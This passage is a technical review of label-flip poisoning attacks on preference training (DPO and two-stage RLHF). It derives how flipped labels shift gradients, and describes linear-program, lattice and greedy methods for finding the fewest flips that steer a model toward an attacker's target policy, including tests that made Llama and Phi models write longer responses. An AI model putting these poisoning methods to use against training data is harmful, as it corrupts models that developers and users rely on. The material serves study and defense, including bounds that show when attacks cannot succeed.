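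The two routes give different policies if every label favours the better response, because DPO then pushes that response's probability towards 1. This would happen with any reference policy, even one that met the condition. In the "only if" half of the proof, Yang, Zhang and colleagues show that DPO's loss falls when the policy moves beyond $\pi^*$ towards the preferred response, but the same calculation works equally well when the condition holds. In the other half, they assume labels in Bradley-Terry proportions, under which the loss would not keep falling. The divergence they describe therefore comes from one-sided labels, a problem Azar and colleagues had already identified.

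The measurements by Yang, Zhang and colleagues still show how far a reference policy's ranking can be from the labels. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of pairs violated the condition. The term that the reward adds to $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ averaged 0.20, while $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ itself had a standard deviation of about 47. Response length probably accounts for some of that spread, since a longer text usually has a lower total probability whatever its quality.

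Such large differences can slow DPO down because each pair's gradient weight shrinks as the policy shifts toward the response labelled as preferred. If $\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ is $-47$, the weight starts at one half and has dropped below 0.01 by the time the two responses are equally likely. A policy can therefore reduce its DPO loss a great deal and still assign the rejected response a higher probability.

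Their proposed repair, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a reward for favouring the labelled winner to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this becomes a margin inside the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta}-\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})-\gamma\Big(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big).$$

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the size of the margin, and $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary DPO. A positive margin keeps the gradient large for longer, especially on responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, CPO had a win rate of 32.6% and DPO had 28.9%.

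The difference was larger when they deliberately damaged the reference policy. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO and CPO on the remaining pairs with their original labels. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of instruction following, DPO's length-corrected win rate was 15% to 17%, and CPO's was 24% to 28%. A corrupted reference policy can therefore harm DPO even if the preference labels are clean. The experiment did not include a two-stage RLHF model, so it does not show whether a reward model would have helped.

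CPO would be a risky choice for data that might be poisoned. Yang, Zhang and colleagues prove that with a large enough $\gamma$, its optimal policy favours the labelled winner in every pair in the dataset, which would include any pairs an attacker has mislabelled. They acknowledge that following the data more closely can amplify its biases, and suggest a smaller $\gamma$ when developers are less confident in the labels.

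## What one flipped label does on each route

Suppose annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, A and B, ten times and prefer A eight times. The reference policy gives both the same probability. Training uses $\beta=0.1$, the default value for DPO according to *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026), with no other regularization. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the odds of A against B are $4^{10}$, or about 1,050,000 to 1. If an attacker flips one label, the count becomes 7 to 3 and the odds fall to about 4,800 to 1. Four flips make the count 4 to 6 and reverse the preference.

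These numbers come from one short calculation. Let $t$ be the implicit reward of A minus that of B. The loss on the ten labels is

$$-8\log\sigma(t)-2\log\sigma(-t),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(t)=0.8$, so $t=\log 4$. The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, so training multiplies the reference odds by $e^{t/\beta}=4^{1/\beta}$. Two-stage RLHF gives the same answer in two steps. The reward model fits a gap of $\log 4$, and the optimal policy for that reward multiplies the odds by $e^{(\log 4)/\beta}$. With $k$ labels out of $n$ for A, both methods give

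$$\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\left(\frac{k}{n-k}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this formula for both methods in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, when the label proportions equal the true preference probabilities. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives it for DPO with any label proportions in the data, so its version covers poisoned labels.

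| Labels for A and B | Flips | Odds of A to B at $\beta=0.1$ | Odds of A to B at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0 | 1,050,000 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 4,800 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 6 and 4 | 2 | 58 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 5 and 5 | 3 | even | even |
| 4 and 6 | 4 | 1 to 58 | 1 to 1.5 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the first flip divides the odds of A over B by about 219, but a user would probably not notice, because the model still answers A more than 99.9% of the time. The flip matters more if B is a response that should almost never appear, since its frequency rises from about one in a million to about one in 4,800.

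With an even reference policy, four flips reverse the preference at any $\beta$, and $\beta$ determines how lopsided the result is. At $\beta=0.1$, a bare majority of 6 to 4 in the labels becomes odds of 58 to 1 in the policy, so an attacker who flips just enough labels to change the majority gets nearly the whole effect.

A higher $\beta$ protects the model only if the reference policy was already good. Suppose the reference policy makes A 10 times as likely as B. With $\beta=0.1$, flipping four labels still puts B ahead by nearly 6 to 1. With $\beta=1$, the same four flips leave A ahead by about 6.7 to 1, and B overtakes A only if the attacker flips all eight labels.

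Real language models end up far from these optima. Chen and colleagues found that on validation data from AlpacaFarm, Zephyr 7B DPO and Tülu 2 DPO 7B each gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 42% of pairs. At the optimum, the formula predicts about 99% for a middling choice of $\beta$. They also found that DPO rarely reverses the order in which the reference model ranks two responses. In an ordinary training run, a false majority would therefore change the model much less than the table suggests, and so would an honest one.

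### Pairs with a single label

If annotators label a pair only once, the count is 1 to 0, and the formula gives the preferred response infinite odds for every $\beta$, as it does whenever the labels are unanimous. Flipping the label drives those odds to zero instead. A larger $\beta$ only slows the movement. When the loss on the pair has fallen to 0.01, the odds of whichever response the label favors have grown about 100-fold at $\beta=1$ and about $10^{20}$-fold at $\beta=0.1$.

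Chen and colleagues point out that a single label is a poor estimate of how many people prefer a response, and should not be confused with unanimity. But the loss treats a single label the same as a unanimous preference. They report that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the aggregated preference.

Aggregating votes helps against an attacker among the annotators, but not against one who can edit the released file. Suppose ten annotators vote 8 to 2 and the publisher releases only the majority choice. The first attacker has to change four votes to reverse the released label. The second has to change only one entry, and DPO then trains on that entry as if the vote had been unanimous.

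With more than two responses, DPO can have a finite optimum even if every pair has a single label. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) treat each label as a vote and represent the votes as a graph, with an arrow from one response to another whenever at least one annotator preferred the first. They show that DPO has a single finite optimum exactly when the arrows lead from every response to every other, directly or through intermediate responses. At that optimum, each response's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $u^{1/\beta}$, where $u$ is the response's Bradley-Terry strength, the exponential of its fitted reward.

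One flip can break this condition. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, once each. The arrows form a loop, all three strengths are equal, and DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. If an attacker flips the last label, A beats both of the others and B beats C. The loss then has no finite minimum, and training pushes the probability of A towards 1 at every $\beta$.

Collecting more votes makes such breaks less likely. In CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which many people judged the same responses, 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of votes meet the condition.

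Holliday and colleagues also prove that DPO is monotone for every $\beta$, meaning that extra support for a response never lowers its probability. In their setting, each response has its own adjustable probability, so an attacker who flips a label in favour of a response cannot make it less likely. This is not guaranteed when responses share features. In the three-response example from Song and colleagues, labels in favour of the second response made it less likely and a third response more likely.

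### Why the gradient shift is constant

Shared features complicate the final policy, but they make the immediate effect of a flip very simple. For comparison $i$, let $\Delta\psi_i$ be the features of the first response minus those of the second, and let $o_i$ be $+1$ if the label prefers the first and $-1$ if it prefers the second. For a log-linear policy, the DPO loss on this comparison is

$$\ell_i(\theta)=-\log\sigma(s_i),\qquad s_i=o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i^{\top}(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

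A flip changes the sign of $s_i$. For any number $s$,

$$-\log\sigma(-s)=\log(1+e^{s})=s+\log(1+e^{-s})=s-\log\sigma(s),$$

so the flip adds exactly $s_i$ to the loss. Since $s_i$ is linear in $\theta$, its gradient is the same everywhere:

$$\nabla\ell_i^{\text{flip}}(\theta)-\nabla\ell_i(\theta)=o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i.$$

This is the central theorem of Yang and colleagues, who prove it by differentiating both losses. Before the flip, the pair pulls the parameters towards the original winner with weight $\sigma(-s_i)$. Afterwards it pulls the opposite way with weight $\sigma(s_i)$. The two weights always add up to 1, so the total change is the same however the model ranks the pair. If the model ranks the pair correctly by an implicit reward gap of 2, the flip removes a pull of 0.12 and adds an opposite pull of 0.88. If the model ranks it wrongly by the same gap, the flip removes 0.88 and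 adds 0.12.

Each flip only adds a linear term to the loss, so it shifts the gradient by the same amount whatever the current parameters are and leaves the curvature unchanged. The shifts from several flips therefore add up. Algorithms that search for the attack with the fewest flips rely on this.

Flips that change the gradient by the same amount can change the policy by different amounts. In the example with ten labels, each flip adds 1 to the slope of the loss with respect to $t$, but the first flip moves the best $t$ by 0.54, the second by 0.44 and the third by 0.41. The loss is flatter when the labels are lopsided, so the same change in slope moves the minimum further.

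The size of the shift is $\beta$ times the distance between the two responses' features, so flipping a label has no effect if the two responses have the same features. This can happen often. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, trained a log-linear policy on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit comments, using a small frozen text encoder for the features. Flipping the label would have had no effect for 35,256 of those comparisons.

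The shift is proportional to $\beta$, and so is the pull of honest labels. Without a penalty, lowering $\beta$ therefore weakens flipped and honest labels equally and leaves the balance between them unchanged. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so an attacker may need more flips to cancel a fixed gradient, but the gradient from honest labels shrinks with $\beta$ too. Lowering $\beta$ also means that a smaller reward gap is enough to produce a given change in the policy.

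The same calculation works for a reward model that is linear in the features, $r_\phi(x,y)=\phi^{\top}\psi(x,y)$. Its loss on comparison $i$ is $-\log\sigma(o_i\,\phi^{\top}\Delta\psi_i)$. A flip adds $o_i\,\phi^{\top}\Delta\psi_i$ to this loss and shifts its gradient by the constant vector $o_i\,\Delta\psi_i$, which is the DPO shift without the factor $\beta$. Yang and colleagues also prove this, but they leave open the effect on the final policy, which they warn depends on how the reinforcement-learning stage turns a poisoned reward into a policy.

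### From the same flips to the same policy

For log-linear policies and linear rewards, a change of variable settles the question. Write both losses in full, as sums over the comparisons, with a penalty on each:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i^{\top}(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)+\frac{\lambda_D}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2,$$

$$\mathcal L_R(\phi)=-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(o_i\,\phi^{\top}\Delta\psi_i\big)+\frac{\lambda_R}{2}\lVert\phi\rVert^2.$$

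Now let $w=\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. The DPO loss becomes

$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(o_i\,w^{\top}\Delta\psi_i\big)+\frac{\lambda_D}{2\beta^2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is the reward-model loss at $\phi=w$ if $\lambda_D=\beta^2\lambda_R$. A positive penalty gives this function a single minimum, $\hat w$. DPO therefore ends at the parameters $\theta_{\text{ref}}+\hat w/\beta$.

In two-stage RLHF, the fitted reward is $\hat w^{\top}\psi(x,y)$. With the same $\beta$ and the same reference policy, the optimal policy is

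$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat w^{\top}\psi(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\big(\theta_{\text{ref}}+\hat w/\beta\big)^{\top}\psi(x,y)\Big).$$

This is the log-linear policy that DPO found. It is optimal for every prompt, so it doesn't matter if the reinforcement-learning stage uses extra unlabelled prompts.

The argument doesn't depend on whether the labels $o_i$ are honest or false, so any set of flips produces the same final policy under DPO and two-stage RLHF. The smallest number of flips that brings the policy within a given distance of a target is therefore also the same, and a proof that no attack with $K$ flips can succeed against one method applies to the other. Yang and colleagues proved their attack guarantees on the DPO loss, without using a reward model, and under these conditions the guarantees also cover two-stage RLHF.

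The correspondence also holds when training stops early. If DPO starts at $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ and takes plain gradient steps with learning rate $\eta$, then $w$ follows exactly the path of a reward model that starts at zero and trains with learning rate $\beta^2\eta$. If DPO and the reward model stop after the same number of steps, and the reinforcement-learning stage then reaches its optimum, both routes still give the same policy.

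The closest published result is by Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*. They show that uncorrupted labels follow a logistic regression model whose true parameter is $\theta^*$ for a linear reward and $\beta(\theta^*-\theta_{\text{ref}})$ for a log-linear policy. They use this to bound the damage from corrupted labels, but do not compare the policies that a particular set of flips would produce.

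Zhou and colleagues do find one difference between the methods. Their guarantee for RLHF requires data that cover the policy used for comparison, while their guarantee for DPO requires data that cover every policy in the class. This does not contradict the correspondence, because their RLHF algorithm differs from standard two-stage RLHF in its second stage. The standard version treats the fitted reward as exact, while theirs chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data.

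### Where the correspondence fails

The condition on the penalties is strict. For the ten labels at $\beta=0.1$, if the two responses differ by 1 in a single feature, the odds of A to B at the minimum are as follows.

| Method and penalty | 8 to 2 | 7 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Either method, no penalty | 1,050,000 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |
| Two-stage RLHF, $\lambda_R=1$ | 7,900 to 1 | 340 to 1 |
| DPO, $\lambda_D=0.01$ | 7,900 to 1 | 340 to 1 |
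| DPO, $\lambda_D=1$ | 1.34 to 1 | 1.22 to 1 |

A developer who used a penalty of 1 for both methods would restrain DPO 100 times as strongly as the reward model, so DPO would barely respond to the labels, whether honest or false. Four flips reverse the preference in every row. When many pairs share features, however, different penalties can also change which response the policy favours.

Without penalties, the condition on $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_R$ holds automatically, but the loss may have no minimum. In their paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues explain that the loss flattens out if the parameters can move indefinitely in a direction that fits the labels, so they assume that training stays within a fixed distance of the reference parameters. Comparing the two methods then requires matching the points where they stop.

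The substitution also requires the policy and the reward model to use the same features. Suppose two responses have identical features in the policy, but the reward model can distinguish them. Flipping their label has no effect on DPO, but it changes the reward weights. Because those weights also score other responses, the flip can alter the behaviour of a policy trained on that reward, even on unrelated prompts. Different features can also make one of the two models misspecified when the other is not.

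In a neural policy, a flip still adds $s_i$ to the loss, but $s_i$ is no longer linear in the parameters. In an appendix to their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues show that the gradient shift becomes

$$o_i\,\beta\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the first and second responses. This vector changes as training proceeds. An attacker can compute it at the target parameters and choose flips that make the total gradient zero there, at the cost of a separate gradient computation for every example. But the loss may have many points with zero gradient, so training on the poisoned data need not end at that one. For a neural reward model, the shift contains gradients of the score instead of gradients of log-probabilities, and no general substitution turns one into the other.

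The robust-DPO paper gives some evidence of how much the shifts change during training. It trains a network with eight hidden units on 6,000 comparisons, 1,800 of them deliberately flipped. At the start, the 1,800 pairs with the largest shifts included 40.9% of the flipped ones. When the shifts were recomputed late in training, the figure was between 41.5% and 45.8%, depending on the training method. This share was fairly stable, but the ranking of the pairs could have changed more, and the network was tiny compared with a language model.

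Finally, the correspondence assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the optimal policy for the fitted reward. Algorithms such as PPO learn only from responses that the policy generates. In the unpenalized example at $\beta=0.1$, one flip raises the frequency of B from one in a million to one in 4,800. Once the policy was close to either optimum, a training run that samples each prompt a few times would almost never generate B, so its samples would barely distinguish the two optima. DPO takes A and B from the dataset and computes the policy's probability of each, so a flipped label affects the gradient even if the policy would almost never generate one of them.

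## The fewest flipped labels that produce a chosen policy

For a log-linear policy, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by a constant vector, and the shifts from several flips add up. An attacker with a target policy can therefore look for the smallest set of labels whose shifts total the change needed to produce that policy. Kusaka and colleagues approach this problem through the reward model and allow fractional changes to label proportions, which makes the smallest attack easy to compute. Yang and colleagues work on the DPO loss directly and require whole flips, which makes the problem hard. Neither group discusses the other's work, but their central equations are the same.

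### Different flips with the same loss

Suppose the dataset holds $N$ comparisons and each response has $d$ features. Let $q_i$ be the share of labels on comparison $i$ that prefer the first response. With a single label, $q_i$ is 0 or 1. A linear reward model with weights $w$ assigns the pair a reward gap $u_i=w^{\top}\Delta\psi_i$, where $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference between the two responses' features. Its loss is

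$$-\sum_i\Big[q_i\log\sigma(u_i)+(1-q_i)\log\sigma(-u_i)\Big]=-\sum_i\log\sigma(-u_i)\;-\;w^{\top}\Phi q,$$

because $\log\sigma(u)-\log\sigma(-u)=u$. Here $\Phi$ is the matrix whose columns are the feature differences. The labels enter the loss only through $\Phi q$, a list of $d$ numbers. Two sets of labels with the same $\Phi q$ give the same loss at every $w$, so they produce the same reward model.

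Take a reward model with one feature, response length, and six comparisons in which annotators preferred the longer response. In five of them the lengths differ by 0.2, and in the sixth they differ by 1. Flipping the first five labels lowers $\Phi q$ by 1, and so does flipping only the sixth. In both cases the loss is

$$5\log(1+e^{-0.2w})+\log(1+e^{w}),$$

which is smallest at $w=0$. The reward then no longer depends on length, and an attacker who had planned five flips needs only one.

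This is the idea behind the first theorem of Kusaka and colleagues, which they prove from the condition that the gradient of the loss is zero. Let $q^A$ be the label shares that some existing attack produces. The cheapest attack with the same effect solves

$$\min_{q'}\;\sum_i|q'_i-q_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi q'=\Phi q^A,\qquad 0\le q'_i\le 1.$$

The number of flipped labels and the constraints can all be written in linear form, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve efficiently even with many thousands of variables. The attacker can start from any label-flipping attack, or from the preference probabilities of a target reward, and use the program to look for an attack that produces the same policy with fewer flipped labels. Kusaka and colleagues call this procedure Poisoning Cost Minimization.

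The solution can contain fractions, such as flipping 0.4 of a label. With ten annotations on the same pair, four can be flipped, but a single annotation has to be rounded to a flip or no flip. By a standard result in linear programming, if the honest labels are all 0 or 1, some optimal solution has at most $d$ fractional entries, since there are only $d$ equations. When there are far more comparisons than features, most labels therefore need no rounding. But once any label is rounded, the loss is no longer guaranteed to be identical, and the theorem doesn't bound the resulting error.

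### How much an attacker can save

Savings depend on how much of the original attack the features cancel out. Let $\delta=q^A-q$ be the change in the labels, and let $P=\Phi^\dagger\Phi$, where $\Phi^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$. Multiplying by $P$ keeps the part of $\delta$ that affects the loss and removes the rest. The second theorem of Kusaka and colleagues gives a floor for the cost of any equivalent attack:

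$$\text{minimum cost}\;\ge\;\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\delta\rVert_\infty}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $P\delta$, and the denominator is the largest entry in absolute value. In the length example, $P\delta$ has five entries of $-0.17$ and one of $-0.83$, so the lower bound is $0.83/0.83=1$, which one flip achieves.

Their third theorem gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest attack, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the shares. If adding $P\delta$ to the honest labels leaves every share between 0 and 1, the attacker can make exactly that change, so the bound is $\lVert P\delta\rVert_1$. This is 1.67 in the example, compared with 5 for the original attack and 1 for the smallest. If some shares fall outside the range, the bound comes from mixing the projected change with the original attack until they all fit. The proportions depend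 on how far the original attack's shares stay from 0 and 1. An attack on single labels leaves no such distance, so the bound is then normally just the size of the original attack. The linear program may still find a smaller attack, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

Having many comparisons and few features helps the attacker because $\Phi q'=\Phi q^A$ then imposes few conditions on many labels. If there are at least as many features as comparisons, and no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, the equation has only one solution, so the original attack already flips the fewest labels possible.

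Kusaka and colleagues tested the transition on random features with 10% of the labels flipped at random. Savings appeared when comparisons outnumbered features by about five to one, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. An attack with $K$ flips has squared length $K$, and with random features about $d/N$ of that remains after the projection. If the remaining entries follow a bell curve, their absolute values sum to about $0.8\sqrt{dK}$. This is less than $K$ when $K$ exceeds about $0.64d$, or, with 10% of labels flipped, when $N$ exceeds about $6.4d$. The calculation also suggests that savings may be small for a very small attack, even on a large dataset, because they depend on the number of flips relative to the number of features.

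In the same tests, the smallest number of flipped labels lay between the lower bound from the second theorem and $\lVert P\delta\rVert_1$ whenever $\lVert P\delta\rVert_1$ was below the number flipped in the original attack. The lower bound and $\lVert P\delta\rVert_1$ differed by a factor of three or four. With one label per comparison and a large dataset, the reward model's predictions under the smaller attack differed from those under the original attack by about 10% of the shift the original attack had caused. More annotations per comparison reduced this error.

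Proposition 4 of Kusaka and colleagues shows that richer features never reduce the minimum number of flipped labels needed to reach a fixed target. It applies when both feature sets can express the target reward and the larger set can produce every pattern of reward gaps that the smaller one can. The result holds because any attack that works against the larger set also works against the smaller one.

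Suppose the length model gains a second feature that differs between the two responses only in the sixth pair, and the attacker still wants all rewards to be equal. The sixth pair's labels must now be evenly split, which takes 0.5 flips, and the other five pairs' labels must be evenly split on average, which takes 2.5. The total rises from 1 flip to 3.

The proposition compares nested sets of features for the same target reward. Two different language models usually have unrelated features, so the proposition doesn't imply that a model with more features is always safer.

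### When training also changes the features

Developers often train the whole reward model, so the features change along with the output weights. Several rewards may then fit the labels equally well, and the starting point and the algorithm determine which one training reaches. Kusaka and colleagues therefore weaken the definition of success, requiring only that the target be one of the best-fitting rewards. Training may still reach a different one after a successful attack.

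They conclude that an attack in this setting needs no more flipped labels than it would with the features frozen at the target's values. In the worst case for the victim, the features become so specialized that the target reward is in effect the only feature. The $d$ equations then reduce to one, which the attacker can satisfy by flipping the labels on the pairs with the largest gaps in target reward.

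The first of these conclusions does not follow from the paper's definition of success. The equation $\Phi q'=\Phi q^A$ makes the target's output weights the best ones for one fixed set of features, but training could still find other features that fit the poisoned labels better. To be the best fit among all available rewards, the target must at least be the best fit among those that use its own features. The attack therefore needs at least as many flipped labels as it would with those features frozen. This agrees with the reasoning behind Proposition 4, since a larger class of rewards adds alternatives that the target must outperform.

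The single-equation program still gives a lower bound on the number of flipped labels, because any successful attack must satisfy that equation. The bound can be far below the number actually needed. Kusaka and colleagues warn that it may be too conservative for defenders, and that an attack designed around it would probably not produce the target reward in practice.

### Fewer flips against DPO-trained language models

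To test whether fewer flips would also suffice outside the theory, Kusaka and colleagues started with RLHFPoison, an existing attack that makes a model write longer responses, which flipped 5% of the training labels. They then applied their linear program, assuming that training would not change the initial model's features, and trained the full language models by DPO for three passes through the data with $\beta=0.1$.

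Phi-3.5-mini has 3,072 features, Llama 2 7B has 4,096 and Llama 2 13B has 5,120. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses, has 73,907 comparisons, and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set (HH-RLHF) has 160,800. In the table, extra length is how much longer the responses are, on average, than those of a model trained on the honest labels.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Reduction in flips | Extra length, original attack | Extra length, cheaper attack |
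|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 7B | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama 2 13B | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. A third dataset, Social-Reasoning-RLHF, had about 3,056 comparisons for training after a fifth was held out for testing. All three models have more features than that, and the program saved nothing on it.

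The effect on response length is less consistent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the attack with fewer flips lengthened responses about as much as the original attack or more. On HH-RLHF, it lost about a fifth of its effect with each Llama model and 51% with Phi-3.5-mini, where it used 30% fewer flips. The Llama differences are smaller than the standard errors of the original attack's results, but the Phi difference is much larger than its standard error of 2 percentage points.

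The theory does not predict this loss, since it implies an identical reward. Rounding may have contributed. For Phi on HH-RLHF, the original attack flips about 8,040 labels and the reduced one about 5,600, while the linear program can leave as many as 3,072 labels with fractional values. The change in features during training may also have contributed, and the experiments don't separate the two possible causes. They also don't include a run of RLHFPoison with the same reduced number of flips, so they cannot show how much of the remaining effect is due to the linear program's choice of labels.

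The tests fall well outside the theorems' assumptions. The theorems assume a reward that is linear in frozen features of the finished response, but the tests had no separate reward model, and DPO trained every layer. A language model's log-probability for a response is a sum over tokens, each with its own normalizing constant, and these constants do not cancel when two different responses are compared. So even a language model with only its output layer trained would not be log-linear in the features that the linear program used.

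Kusaka and colleagues proved that some attacks on a frozen-feature model have equivalents that flip fewer labels. They observed, but did not prove, that attacks chosen this way still lengthen the responses of fully trained models.

### Choosing whole flips for DPO

Yang and colleagues choose target parameters $\theta^\dagger$ for a log-linear policy and compute $g^\dagger$, the gradient of the honest DPO loss at that point. Flipping comparison $i$ adds the constant vector $v_i=o_i\beta\,\Delta\psi_i$ to the gradient, where $o_i=\pm1$ is the label. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the attacker solves

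$$\min_{z\in\{0,1\}^N}\;\sum_i z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad Vz=-g^\dagger,$$

where $z_i=1$ means that label $i$ is flipped. After the flips, the gradient at the target is zero, so with a quadratic penalty on the parameters, training must end there. The problem is a binary sparse approximation, which means building a given vector by adding as few columns as possible, with no column used more than once.

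A real attacker can tolerate some error. If the gradient remaining at the target has length at most $\varepsilon$, the trained policy is within $\ell_1$ distance $\epsilon_\pi$ of the target policy whenever $\varepsilon\le m\,\epsilon_\pi/(2\sqrt d)$, where $m$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $d$ is the number of features. The attacker therefore has to make the remaining gradient smaller when the loss is flatter or there are more features.

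To see how this relates to the linear program, leave out the penalty and let $p_i^\dagger$ be the probability that the target policy's implicit reward gives to the first response winning comparison $i$. Then

$$g^\dagger=\beta\,\Phi(p^\dagger-q).$$

Flipping the labels in $z$ changes $\Phi q$ by $-Vz/\beta$, so the condition $Vz=-g^\dagger$ means that the poisoned labels $q'$ must satisfy $\Phi q'=\Phi p^\dagger$. Kusaka and colleagues impose the same constraint, with $p^\dagger$ as the attack's label shares, and differ only in allowing each $z_i$ to be any number between 0 and 1. The correspondence still holds with a penalty on the parameters, which adds a known vector to $g^\dagger$.

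In the length example, suppose the target is the reference policy, so that the model learns nothing about length. The gradient at that policy is $-\beta$. Five of the columns are $0.2\beta$ each and the sixth is $\beta$. The five sum to $\beta$, so flipping either those five labels or the sixth alone solves the equation, as before.

Because labels can only be flipped whole, deciding whether any acceptable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Yang and colleagues assume that a solution exists and develop two ways to search for it.

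### Lattice and greedy searches

Their Binary-Aware Lattice Attack temporarily allows each column to be used any whole number of times. The possible sums then form a lattice, a regular grid of points, and the task becomes finding the grid point nearest to $-g^\dagger$. Cryptographers have studied this problem for decades. A direct solution might use one column three times and another minus twice, however, and neither makes sense for a label. Yang and colleagues therefore minimize

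$$\lVert Vz+g^\dagger\rVert^2+M^2\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

where $M$ sets a penalty on large coefficients. When every coefficient is 0 or 1, $\lVert z\rVert^2$ is simply the number of flips. The algorithm rewrites the lattice in terms of shorter, more nearly perpendicular vectors, then rounds the coordinates one at a time.

If negative coefficients are not allowed, a large $M$ ensures that the exact minimizer uses no column more than once. But if $M$ is too large, flipping nothing gives a lower objective value than carrying out the attack. A small enough $M$ ensures that the best 0-or-1 solution is the attack with the fewest flips. These requirements can conflict, and Yang and colleagues prove that no value of $M$ works for every dataset. In their synthetic test, the guarantee against repeated columns required $M$ to be at least 1.69, while the guarantee of fewest flips required it to be below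 about 0.68. On real preference data, the thresholds were 6.72 and 1.32. No $M$ therefore met the conditions for both guarantees in either test, although the method recovered nearly all the correct flips when $M$ was small.

Both guarantees also apply to the exact minimizer, which the rounding algorithm may not find. In the worst case, the distance between the algorithm's solution and the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of comparisons. The preparation also becomes slow as that number grows, so Yang and colleagues used this method only on small sets.

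The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack is a greedy method for larger sets. It tracks the residual, the part of $-g^\dagger$ that the chosen flips have not yet produced. At each step it picks the unused column whose direction is closest to the residual's and subtracts that column from the residual. It repeats this until the budget runs out or the residual is small enough.

The greedy method can be misled when many columns point in similar directions. The relevant measure is the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. Let $b$ and $B$ be the lengths of the shortest and longest columns. If an exact attack with $K$ flips exists and

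$$\mu<\frac{b}{(2K-1)B},$$

the greedy method finds it in $K$ steps. This condition is demanding. With columns of equal length and $K=10$, no two columns may have a cosine above 0.053. Two comparisons with almost the same feature difference are enough to break it, and a large preference dataset is likely to contain many such pairs.

Without the condition, the greedy method can also choose a flip that increases the residual. It ranks columns by the absolute value of their alignment with the residual, but a flip can only add its column in one direction, so the highest-ranked column may point away from what the attacker needs.

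### Proving that a given number of flips is too few

A defender would like a guarantee that no attack with $K$ flips can reach a particular target. Yang and colleagues give three such results, all of which limit how far $K$ flips can move the gradient.

The simplest assumes that feature vectors have length at most 1. A single flip then moves the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so a successful attack needs at least

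$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

flips. A second result uses $\lVert V\rVert$, the greatest factor by which the matrix $V$ can stretch a vector. No attack with $K$ flips succeeds if $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon>\sqrt K\,\lVert V\rVert$. The third uses coherence and rules out $K$ flips if

$$(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon)^2>B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The coherence result accounts for the fact that flips pointing in different directions only partly reinforce one another. If all columns were perfectly aligned, ten flips could move the gradient by $10B$. Yang and colleagues measured a coherence of 0.263 on a subset of real comparisons selected for low coherence, which lowers the limit to $5.8B$. They measured 0.807 on a random subset, which gives a limit of $9.1B$, only slightly tighter than assuming perfect alignment.

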